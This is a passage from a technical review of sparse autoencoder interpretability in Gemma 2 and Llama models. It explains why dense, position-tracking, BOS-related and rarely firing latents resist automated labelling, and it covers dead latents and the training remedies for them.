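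| Share of tokens on which each quantity is present | Average active latents, true directions | Average active latents, diagonals | Extra cost of the diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 95% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

When the extra penalty is near zero, training barely favors the true directions, and the seed may determine which directions the SAE learns. This would explain why the subspace recurs across seeds but the individual latents don't. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's true dense directions without aligning with them. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* made a similar suggestion and added that such latents might well look uninterpretable at a glance.

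Gerasimov and colleagues produced this outcome in artificial data. Their SAEs recovered the subspace containing a group of known features, but the individual latents didn't match the features. This shows that the outcome is possible, but not that it happens to dense latents, since most of the unstable latents they found in GPT-2 rarely fired.

The problem should be worst for opposite pairs that together fire on nearly every token. It is much less serious for a latent that fires on 10% or 15% of tokens and has no close partner, because the penalty still favors the true direction. Some of the letter latents at layer 25 may be of this kind, since they fire on 11% to 16% of tokens and their antipodality scores vary widely.

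Some dense latents may also not correspond to any dense quantity in the model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and they consider telling these apart from true dense features an open problem. Neither the removal experiment nor the seed comparison can distinguish the two. If many sparse features lie in the same small subspace, at least one of them will be present on most tokens. SAEs with different seeds could then find the same subspace, and deleting it would remove the dense latents.

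Each label describes a single latent. If a dense latent tracks a mix of several quantities, its label could fail even though each quantity would be easy to describe separately. A label that did fit the mix might not fit any latent in an SAE trained with another seed.

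## What do the dense latents represent?

Some dense latents have a recognizable function, but knowing it often doesn't produce a label that predicts when the latent fires. Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope's 16K-wide residual-stream SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and sorted the dense latents into six classes. These relate to position in the text, the document's current topic, the model's confidence, the first letter of the next token, parts of speech, and the direction along which activations vary most. Dense latents mostly depend on position and word type in the early layers, become more conceptual in the middle layers, and mostly shape the output in the last layers.

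### Latents whose topic changes with the document

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay on for long runs of consecutive tokens. Some of these form opposite pairs, and the active latent in a pair often switches when the text moves to a new topic. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 are one such pair. In one document, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

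Sun and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. The explanations were often specific when all five examples came from one document (mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, for example), but vague when they came from different documents ("Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts"). Sun and colleagues call the latents context-binding and hypothesize that these pairs work like registers in a computer, with contents that depend on the current document.

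If that is right, no fixed label can work. A labelling model normally gets snippets from many documents, so it would look for a common topic where there is none. A label such as "the main topic of the passage" doesn't help, because latent 2009 fires on main topics too. To use such a label, the scorer would need information about which topic each latent represents in that document, which a 32-token snippet usually doesn't contain. A separate label for each document might be accurate, but it wouldn't apply to other documents.

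The main evidence for the hypothesis is a steering experiment by Sun and colleagues, who changed Gemma 2 2B's activations while it was writing. They gave the model passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair fired for at least five tokens in a row. The model then wrote one normal continuation and one steered towards each latent. To steer it, they removed the activation's components along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage.

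Gemini judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, or marked it unclear. An unsteered continuation may already be closer to one latent's phrases, so Sun and colleagues took only the cases where steering changed the verdict and measured how often it changed in the intended direction. This share would be about 50% if steering only added noise. It was 81.5% for latents 15275 and 11449 at layer 13 and 76.5% for latents 14906 and 14599 at layer 12, both above the 75% cutoff for calling a pair context-binding.

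The judge could usually match a continuation to one of the latents when the example phrases came from the same document. For the 11 pairs that did best on flips, the share of "unclear" verdicts was 2% to 5% with phrases from the same document and 53% to 80% with phrases from other documents. For latents 7541 and 2009, it rose from 4% to 71%. So steering brought up topics from the current document that had little visible connection to what the latents had fired on elsewhere.

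Sun and colleagues say another explanation is difficult to rule out. The pair might encode one abstract property, such as whether a passage gives background or reports something new. Steering towards "background" in the casino article would then produce more facts about the casino. The judge would match these facts to phrases from the same article, but might miss the abstract connection to phrases from other articles.

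The rise in "unclear" verdicts does little to show which reading is correct, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble phrases about healthcare in either case. A better test would be to study a pair of latents in many documents and then try to predict which latent will take which topic in a new one. If the predictions were reliable, the pair would have a fixed meaning that someone could in principle write down.

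Topics may instead have fixed codes that are each spread over many directions. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a dense 24-dimensional channel alongside SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The channel took over much of the dense latents' role, and the number of dense latents fell by up to 84%. Removing what the channel carried reduced accuracy in classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance.

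A classifier can only work across questions if a topic is represented in roughly the same way each time, which suggests that the dense part of the activation has a consistent code for topics, at least for broad ones such as exam subjects. A single direction in that code might be positive for casinos and healthcare and negative for many other topics, with no theme connecting them. Latent 7541 would then usually fire on healthcare in other documents too. If it were a register instead, it could hold healthcare in one document and something else in the next. No single label would describe the latent in either case, but researchers could still describe the whole subspace if the code is fixed.

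### Latents that affect the model's confidence

A language model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Some directions in the vector's space affect these scores much more than others. A singular value decomposition, W_U = UΣVᵀ, ranks perpendicular directions by the size of this effect. The directions at the bottom of the ranking, which barely change any token's score directly, make up the quasi-nullspace of W_U.

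A substantial part of the residual stream's length nevertheless lies in this subspace. One explanation involves RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries just before the unembedding. Adding length in this subspace therefore shrinks all the token scores and makes the prediction less confident.

For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the output of W_U has length 3 and the nullspace part has length 4. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after normalization the first part is only 3/5 as large as it would be without the nullspace part. If the scores of the two leading tokens would otherwise differ by 3, they now differ by 1.8. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of the likelier one falls from 95% to 86%. The entropy of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty, rises from 0.28 to 0.59 bits.

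Sun and colleagues counted a latent as nullspace-aligned if the part of its encoder vector in the ten weakest directions was more than 0.2 times as long as the whole vector. For a random vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, this ratio would be about 0.07. The cutoff is well above chance but still low, because a latent right at the cutoff has only 4% of its encoder vector's squared length in these directions and may respond to much else. At layer 25, 40% of the dense latents exceed the cutoff.

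Sun and colleagues tested whether such latents affect confidence by replacing the residual stream's value along a latent's direction with a constant and measuring how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They did this on 10,000 tokens of web text for the latents with an alignment above 0.3, and for 50 random latents as a control. Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones. Latent 14325 had an especially large effect, and removing its direction made the model more confident.

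They then repeated the test with RMSNorm's divisor frozen, so that removing the direction could no longer rescale the rest of the vector, and the change in entropy was much smaller. If latent 14325 had mainly worked by raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens, freezing the divisor would have made little difference. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlates strongly with the model's output entropy. These results are good evidence that the pair regulates confidence.

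An ordinary label misses this role because the model's next-token predictions can be uncertain in text about any topic. The tokens that nullspace latents promote are mostly under-trained tokens, which rarely appeared in the training data, so they give little useful information to a labelling method that also uses promoted tokens. A label such as "places where the next word is hard to predict" might work better for latent 14325 or its opposite, but the scorer would have to guess from the text how uncertain Gemma's predictions were.

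That label would not suit the whole class, though, because some nullspace latents hardly changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track other internal signals, such as one involved in attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of what they mean.

### Latents that promote or suppress a letter

Neuronpedia gets its lists of promoted tokens by multiplying a latent's direction d_i by W_U, which researchers call projecting the latent onto the vocabulary. The multiplication requires no text and gives each token a number, which is positive if the latent promotes the token and negative if it suppresses it.

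Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. They called a latent an alphabet latent if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring spaces. So many tokens would almost never share a first letter by chance. At layer 25, 114 latents met this criterion, and 21 of them were dense. The table shows a few examples.

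| Latent | Letters | Firing frequency | Share of the 100 tokens that start with the first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 16% | 98% |
| 30 | T | 16% | 99% |
| 2651 | U | 11% | 93% |
| 357 | B, often BR | 0.6% | 91% |
| 12114 | S, often SL | 0.6% | 95% |

The broad latents mostly affect short tokens that share only a first letter, while the narrow ones affect longer tokens that share a prefix. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one general feature among several more specific latents. Alphabet latents are dense only at the model's final layer.

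Labels written from activating text fail to describe these latents because the latents represent the first letter of the next token, while the labelling model is shown the current token highlighted. The words before a possible word starting with R have little in common. Latent 584 promotes "Po" and "Pok" but is labelled as being about SQL queries, and that label may be wrong for this reason.

But the letter alone isn't a usable explanation for the dense latents. Latent 2651 fires on 11% of tokens, and far fewer than 11% of English words start with U, so most of the time when it fires, the next token doesn't start with U. The latent may respond to a slight chance of a U-word, or it may suppress U-words. Knowing exactly which tokens it affects isn't enough to predict when it fires.

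In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied vocabulary projection to latents in general, in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for latents whose ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens), and whose effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 24% of latents per layer met these criteria. The percentage depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs.

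They also checked that the projection predicts what a latent does. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama, they switched off 100 of the passing latents per layer, each on the text where it fired most strongly. The score of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. When they switched off latents that had failed the test but had an equally large effect on the activation, the median change was only 0.02 to 0.13.

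How well vocabulary projection works depends on the model. In Llama, almost no latents passed in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, whereas Llama uses separate matrices, so the directions that recognize tokens in Llama's early layers reveal little when projected through its unembedding. If Llama's SAEs have dense alphabet latents, vocabulary projection should therefore be able to find them near the output. In early layers, a failed projection would be weak evidence that a latent has no role.

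### Latents for meaningful words

Some dense latents in the early layers depend on a token's part of speech. Sun and colleagues ran 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with grammatical tags, through the model and checked how well the tags predicted when each latent fired. Single categories such as verbs or articles were poor predictors, but a broad category they call "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better. At layer 2, latent 15089 fires on these words, while latent 13092 fires on proper nouns and on words such as "the" and "in".

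They scored the predictions by AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since a token either is or isn't a meaningful word, and the latent either fires or doesn't, the AUC is a simple average:

AUC = ½ (share of the latent's firings that are on meaningful words + share of its silent tokens that are other words)

Many dense latents in the early layers score about 0.8, just above the class's cutoff of 0.75. A label can score this well and still leave much of a latent's behavior unexplained. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires on 12% of tokens, all of them meaningful words. The first share is 1 and the second is 50/88, or 0.57, so the AUC is 0.78. The latent meets the cutoff but doesn't fire on about three quarters of meaningful words, and the label doesn't indicate which meaningful words it does fire on.

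A labelling model can easily miss even this partial pattern, because it looks for what the highlighted words have in common, and a category that covers most of a dictionary doesn't look like a pattern. Some latents' existing labels about "nouns" or "discourse" may be attempts to describe such a broad category.

Anthropic found similar latents in its cross-layer transcoder, though it had previously assumed that dense latents were mostly noise. One of the ten densest fires on content words, and others fire on newlines, on commas, and where a sentence is unlikely to end. A label for commas is easy to write and test, so firing often doesn't by itself make a latent hard to explain.

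*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports dense latents for numeric data and for topic sentences. Numbers are as easy to spot as commas. Topic sentences are harder to recognize because a scorer needs the surrounding paragraph, which short snippets often cut off.

### Latents along the main direction of variation

Reconstructing the first principal component removes a lot of error, so SAE training favors latents that represent it and are active much of the time. Sun and colleagues counted a latent in this class if its cosine similarity with the component was above 0.75. One pair of opposite latents consistently met this threshold. Other dense latents lay mostly outside even the top five components combined, so reconstructing the largest directions of variation explains only a few dense latents. At layer 12, changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed the pair nor produced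 many more like it.

The name of this class describes the direction of its latents but doesn't explain what they represent. Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret these latents, which didn't fit any of the other classes. Labels based on activating text may fail simply because high variance is a property of the activations and has no obvious counterpart in the text.

Deng and colleagues give principal components a larger role, identifying the contents of their 24-dimensional channel with the top components and with outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values. This is compatible with the result for the top five components, since dense latents could lie mostly in lower-ranked ones. It suggests that a pair of latents along the first component is part of a larger structure and may be hard to interpret on its own.

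Some dense latents also point in nearly the same direction as the SAE's fixed offset, which is probably close to the average activation. If so, these latents may adjust how much of that average a token has, which would help reconstruction but be hard to describe as a property of text.

### What the classes leave out

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and their standard for "explained" is looser than a label score. The tests for nullspace, alphabet and principal-component latents examine only a latent's weights, so a latent can pass even if no one can predict when it fires. The steering test measures what happens when researchers turn a latent on. The test for position latents uses the activation's value along the latent's direction, whether or not the latent fires. Of the six classes, only the meaningful-word class has a test that compares a description with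 the latent's actual firing.

The boundaries between classes are also somewhat arbitrary. Sun and colleagues chose reasonable cutoffs to give an overview and don't expect the tests to be perfect. A few latents passed two tests, most often the test for meaningful words and one other. Sun and colleagues assigned each of these to the class whose test they trusted more.

The unexplained half may include latents with roles that no one has thought to test for. Anthropic couldn't interpret four of its ten densest latents but suspects that they have roles too. However, if some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, they may have no single role.

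It is unclear how far these classes apply to other SAEs. Sun and colleagues developed them mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with one width and one sparsity level per layer. Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK on a larger model that has separate input and output embedding matrices. Position and confidence are important in any language model, so Llama probably has dense directions for them too, but its SAEs may divide those directions among latents differently.

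Some SAEs have a quite different kind of dense latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE for Pythia, a family of open language models, in which about 10% of latents fire more than 90% of the time. This was the most extreme SAE in the study. Most dense latents in Gemma 2 2B seem to form opposite pairs that take turns firing, but these latents fire too often to do that. A latent that is almost always on is also hard to label from its firing alone, because most of the information is in the few tokens where it is off or in the changes in its strength.

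## Why do latents that track position or the first token resist description?

A position latent depends on how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. Such a latent can be simple to describe with a number, but a labelling model usually sees only short excerpts that don't show how much text came before. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token excerpts to miss latents that depend on longer contexts, but longer excerpts would have meant showing fewer examples or paying for a stronger model. SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, uses only 21 tokens, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a window of only 64.

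### A latent that counts tokens

A hypothetical latent could have the value t/100 at token t of a 1,024-token context. With a threshold of 6, it would fire from about token 600 onwards, on 41% of tokens.

Suppose a latent's activation rises with token position. SAEBench would give the labelling model 15 windows of text, ten from the latent's highest peaks and five sampled in proportion to activation, with brackets around the tokens on which the latent is active. The ten peak windows would all come from the very end of their contexts, and every token in them would have brackets. The text might come from a recipe, a court ruling and a football report. Listing the activation strengths wouldn't help much, because they would rise only from about 10.0 to 10.2 across a window. The labelling model would probably answer "general text" or name a theme that the windows don't share.

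The test uses 14 new windows without brackets: two from the peaks, two from the weighted sample and ten chosen at random. About 42% of random windows would include a token past the 600th, so the latent would be active in roughly eight of the 14. A scorer given the label "general text" would predict activity in every window and score about 59%. The correct label, "tokens after about the 600th", would do no better, because the scorer can't tell a window's position in the text. If the windows included token numbers, the same label could score 100%.

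Short passages are also a problem because this latent would never fire in the 256-token passages that Paulo and colleagues used or in Neuronpedia's 128-token passages. Paulo and colleagues report that 15% of latents in the average 131K-wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired with 256-token passages, compared with 5% at the training length of 1,024 tokens. Some of the difference may come from latents that need a late position, though others may just need more context.

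### Finding position latents by correlation

Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by using the position of each token directly. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B and projected the residual stream at every token onto each dense latent's direction d_i. They then compared this projection with the distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the input, using Spearman's rank correlation:

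ρ = corr(rank(d_i · x_t), rank(t − b_t))

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and b_t is the position of the most recent boundary. Because ρ compares ranks, it is 1 for any projection that always rises with distance, even if the rise isn't linear. A latent that points the opposite way has a projection of the opposite sign, so Sun and colleagues counted a latent as a position latent if |ρ| was above 0.4. They used projections instead of firings because they expected the direction to encode position even at tokens where the latent stays below its threshold.

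| Type | Distance measured from | Where it occurs in Gemma 2 2B | Example at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-tracking | Last period | Mostly before layer 10 | 4341 |
| Paragraph-tracking | Last newline | Mostly before layer 10 | 8680 |
| Context-tracking | Start of the input | Throughout the model | 697 |

Sun and colleagues give an example of why a model would track position: it has to know how long a sentence has been running to predict when the sentence will end.

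The three types should differ in how hard they are to label. Latent 4341 is most active at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences, and a 21-token window often includes a sentence start. Paragraph starts are rarer, and almost no window includes the start of a 1,024-token context.

The distance from the last newline also only approximates what latent 8680 tracks. A latent that counted tokens since the last newline would have reset when Sun and colleagues added newlines to a passage purely as formatting. Latent 8680 did not reset, so it seems to follow the real paragraph breaks. A formula based on newlines would therefore fail on text with a line break at the end of every printed line, while the description "near the start of a paragraph" would still be right.

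Sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents are hard to tell apart because periods and newlines tend to occur together, so a latent that correlates with one usually correlates with the other. Sun and colleagues think some of these latents may mix two separate directions in the model.

### Position latents in GPT-2

Among the dense latents that Gao and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small, the two densest always tracked position. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more as the context went on. The other was active on about 35% and fired more on earlier tokens, except the first. Gao and colleagues suspect that both would fire more often if TopK didn't remove their weaker activations. If so, position alone can't predict exactly when they fire, because that also depends on how strong the other latents are. Llama Scope's switch from TopK's ranking to a threshold should remove this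 dependence.

The third densest latent was always one for the first token. Its most common activation was between 14.6 and 14.8, and activations of that size occurred only on the first token. But the latent was active on about 30% of all tokens, mostly at much lower strengths and with no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues conjecture that this weak firing is interference from later activations that happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. The label "first token" would therefore describe the large activations but miss nearly all the others. In 128-token passages, first tokens would account for less than 3% of the latent's firing.

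Position is easiest to study before GPT-2's first layer, where each activation is just the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, could therefore test an SAE on every combination of the two. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its position score:

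p_i = max over pos of (mean over tok of f_i(tok, pos))

About 50 of the 24,576 latents had high scores. Most covered a range of neighboring positions, while the first few positions had latents of their own. Their activations hardly varied with the token, so a plot of activation against position describes each one almost completely. Chughtai and Lau caution that describing each latent separately, even accurately, misses how the latents' directions are arranged relative to one another.

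These descriptions hold only for the 128 positions the SAE was trained on. At later positions, latents for much earlier positions fired, and so did latents for the wrong tokens. One latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" fired on the fragment "leep". This problem is probably less serious for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, because their models use rotary embeddings, which build position into the attention computation instead of adding a vector for each position. When He and colleagues tested Llama Scope on texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times its training length, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was only 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

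### Why the BOS token is different

The input to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 normally starts with a BOS token. This token carries no information about the text that follows, but it receives a lot of attention. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, and a head with nothing useful to retrieve can put most of that weight on the first token, which is therefore called an attention sink.

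Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, separated the effect of the BOS token from the effect of being in the first position. They counted how many attention heads gave the first position a weight above 0.3.

| Model and layers | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the first two layers | 95.4% | 95.4% |
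| Mistral-7B-v0.3, all layers | 87.5% | 1.9% |

In Llama, whatever token comes first becomes the sink after two layers, whereas in Mistral the sink depends on BOS itself. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, which prevents tokens late in a long text from attending to the first token.

A model can recognize the first position because the first token can attend only to itself, whereas later tokens average over several others. In a simplified model by Peng and colleagues, the vectors being averaged have length 1 and share a common direction, with cosine similarity α to it. If p_j is the attention weight on token j, the expected squared length of the average c is

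E‖c‖² = α² + (1 − α²) Σ p_j²

The sum is 1 for the first token, but only 1/64 for a token that attends equally to 64 others. With α² = 0.3, the typical length is 1 in the first case and about 0.56 in the second. In Llama-3.1-8B's first layer, without BOS, the measured lengths were 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token at index 64. The MLPs respond to this difference by turning the first token's activation into a very long vector with a nearly fixed direction.

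Later layers barely change that vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that what these layers add to the few coordinates with extreme values is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values themselves. In Llama 3 8B, the extreme values last until the MLP of the final layer cancels them. In the first-generation Gemma 7B, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the BOS vector is long from the start, and the model shortens the vectors of the other tokens instead. Gemma 2 may follow either pattern or neither.

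### What happens when an SAE is applied to BOS

Neither suite's SAEs were trained on BOS activations. Lieberum and colleagues left special tokens out of their evaluation, SAEBench normally masks them, and Paulo and colleagues discarded BOS activations when labelling Gemma Scope. But anyone who runs a whole text through an SAE without a mask will still get latent activations for BOS.

Because the BOS token comes first and attends only to itself, its activation at a given layer is the same in every text. Each SAE therefore has a fixed set of latents that fire on BOS, and a single run of the model would be enough to list them. No one seems to have published these lists for either suite.

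Many latents could fire on the BOS token at once. Suppose that ordinary activations in Llama have length 100, the BOS activation has length 2,000, and a latent fires when its value exceeds 10. If the latent's encoder weights have length 1 and its bias is zero, it fires on an ordinary activation only when the cosine similarity between the weights and the activation exceeds 0.1, which almost never happens by chance in 4,096 dimensions. For BOS, the similarity only has to exceed 0.005, and about 37% of random directions are at least that similar. In a 32K-wide SAE, about 12,000 latents would fire on BOS. Real encoder weights aren't random, so the true number could be very different. TopK would have limited it to 50, but the thresholds in the released SAEs set no such limit.

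It is also unclear whether Neuronpedia's examples include BOS activations. Most of the labels for latent 14186 at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B mention BOS, which suggests that the examples do include them. This evidence is indirect, because the passages given to the labelling models might have started with the token without showing an activation on it.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained without examples of BOS, so a latent that fires on BOS learned to reconstruct something else, such as the first few words of a text, and responds to BOS as a side effect. If latent 14186 does fire on BOS, its BOS labels may describe this side effect. The first-token latent in GPT-2 is different, because Gao and colleagues included first positions in training and their SAEs could learn a latent for them.

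One could test whether a latent fires on BOS only because the activation vector is so long by shrinking the vector to an ordinary length and running the SAE again. Such a latent would stop firing, while one whose direction resembles that of BOS might continue. One could also check whether the latent fires on the first real words of many different texts.

Masking BOS by name doesn't always solve the problem. If someone runs Llama without BOS, the first ordinary word becomes the sink and gets the same kind of extreme activation. The SAE then receives an input unlike anything in its training data, and a mask for special tokens doesn't remove it.

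Replacing the first token's activation with an SAE's reconstruction can also harm the model's predictions. In the layers of GPT-2 small where the first token's activation has a very large norm, Gao and colleagues found that replacing activations this way raised the prediction loss more at the first position than at later ones, even though the relative reconstruction error was smaller at the first position.

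### When a formula is good enough

Many position latents have a usable explanation, but testing it requires token numbers or a view of the whole passage. "Fires on tokens after about the 600th" is as short and precise as any label on Neuronpedia. If a latent responds less regularly to position, a plot of its average activation against position could replace the written label.

But a correlation above 0.4 does not guarantee that a formula will work. The table shows how often position alone would correctly predict firing for a latent that is active on half of all tokens. These rates hold if the latent fires whenever its projection is above the median, and if projection and distance are jointly normal after each is converted to ranks and rescaled.

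| Rank correlation with distance | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A latent near the cutoff tracks position to some extent, but position would still leave most of its behavior unexplained. The clearest cases, such as the GPT-2 latents in Chughtai and Lau's plots, can be explained almost completely without any label.

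## What can be known about latents that almost never fire?

A latent that never fires on a sample of text may be dead, meaning that no text activates it. It may also represent a concept missing from the sample, such as an obscure chess opening. Or it may be badly trained and fire occasionally on unrelated texts. A latent for a rare concept probably has a usable explanation that no one has found yet, while a dead or badly trained one has none. Most samples are too short to distinguish these cases.

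### How silence depends on the sample

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, and its firings are independent of one another, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

He and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 tokens to count inactive latents in Llama Scope, so a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens on average had a 37% chance of being counted as inactive. They aimed for about 10% of latents to be inactive, and acknowledge that this group includes both ultra-rare features and possible training failures.

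A latent that rarely fires is more likely to do so in a longer sample. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia searches 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens for their labels, and Lieberum and colleagues used about 20 million to measure firing frequencies in Gemma Scope. For each sample, the table shows the chance that a latent never fires.

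| Sample | Fires once per 100,000 tokens | Once per million | Once per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope's check (100,000 tokens) | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Neuronpedia (3.2 million) | about 0% | 4% | 73% |
| Paulo and colleagues (10 million) | about 0% | about 0% | 37% |
| Gemma Scope's frequency counts (20 million) | about 0% | about 0% | 13% |

These figures are probably too low, because firings tend to come in bursts. A latent for a little-known band might fire ten times in one article and then not again for a million tokens. It still averages one firing per 100,000 tokens, but its chance of not firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens is about 90% rather than 37%.

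Labeling a latent takes much more text than showing that it isn't dead. Llama Scope's interpretability ratings used 20 contexts per latent, and collecting that many for a latent that fires once per million tokens takes about 20 million tokens. Collecting the 140 snippets that Paulo and colleagues normally require would take about 140 million. That much text is available, since Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 4 billion tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would have fired about 4,000 times in such a run.

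### How latents die

Training adjusts a latent's weights according to how its activity affects the loss. When a latent doesn't fire, it has no effect on the loss, so its weights receive no gradient and don't change.

Many latents are silent from the start, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed. Before training, a latent's value is the product of its random encoder weights w and the activation x. If μ is the average activation, this value has two parts:

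w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can lift the total above zero. This happens often when some coordinates of the activations have a large average and vary little. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the varying part is roughly normal, the share of latents that never rise above zero in 100,000 samples is

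Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero for a γ of 1, about 20% for a γ of 5, and approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK makes it worse, because a latent also has to rank among the K strongest on at least one token.

γ predicted the share of latents below zero well across 454 combinations of model and layer (rank correlation 0.82). SAEs trained with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of their latents were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein model. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but these SAEs normally had only 8,192 latents, and they didn't try Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. They recommend starting the SAE's bias at the center of the activations, which removes the constant part. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both started their biases at zero. Whether that caused any latents to die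 depends on γ at each layer, which anyone could calculate from a modest sample of activations.

Latents can also die during training, and the problem grows with width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in SAEs for GPT-2 small when they took no precautions. They also cite an SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In both cases "dead" means that a latent did not fire for 10 million tokens, a much stricter definition than Llama Scope's.

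### What training can do about it

There are three common remedies for dead latents. Resampling gives a dead latent new weights, often pointing towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss uses the dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed, which gives them a gradient. A gradual schedule starts training with many active latents and increases sparsity later.

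Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss called AuxK. If e is the reconstruction error and ê is an approximation of e built from the dead latents with the highest values, the full loss is

reconstruction loss + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. They combined this with encoder weights that start out parallel to the decoder directions, and only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. AuxK also works on some other kinds of data. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, it cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

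*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that the standard version of AuxK provides no gradient to latents with negative values, and proposes a modified version that does. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly keeps latents from dying during training and does little for those that were negative from the start.

The two suites relied mainly on gradual schedules to limit dead latents. Gemma Scope raised the sparsity penalty from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of training for the narrowest SAEs. It also started with parallel encoder and decoder weights, but its training recipe lists neither resampling nor an auxiliary loss. Llama Scope lowered K from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training, because with a fixed K some latents didn't fire until halfway through. It left out the auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem in its SAEs.

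### Why wider SAEs have more rare latents

Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies for six SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 and an L0 of about 50 active latents per token. Most latents fire less often in the wider SAEs. Because L0 stays about the same, the average firing frequency must fall as the width grows, from one firing per 330 tokens in the narrowest SAE to one per 10,500 in the widest. A few dense latents pull the average up, so a typical latent in the widest SAE probably fires less often than this average.

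Llama Scope's 128K-wide SAEs show the same shift relative to the 32K-wide ones, and He and colleagues accept that the share of inactive latents may exceed 10% in larger SAEs. The 10% is a training guideline, so it doesn't give the actual share of inactive latents in the suite. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 SAEs were dead, apparently by Neuronpedia's count.

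### Why these latents don't lower the scores

Labelling runs usually skip latents with too few examples. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the *SAEBench* (2025) protocol and drops any latent with fewer than about 15 activations in 5 million tokens, or three per million. Neuronpedia's scoring run for the layer-12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B used the same cutoff of 15 but over 2 million tokens, or 7.5 per million. A latent that fires five times per million tokens would therefore probably be scored in the first run but not in the second.

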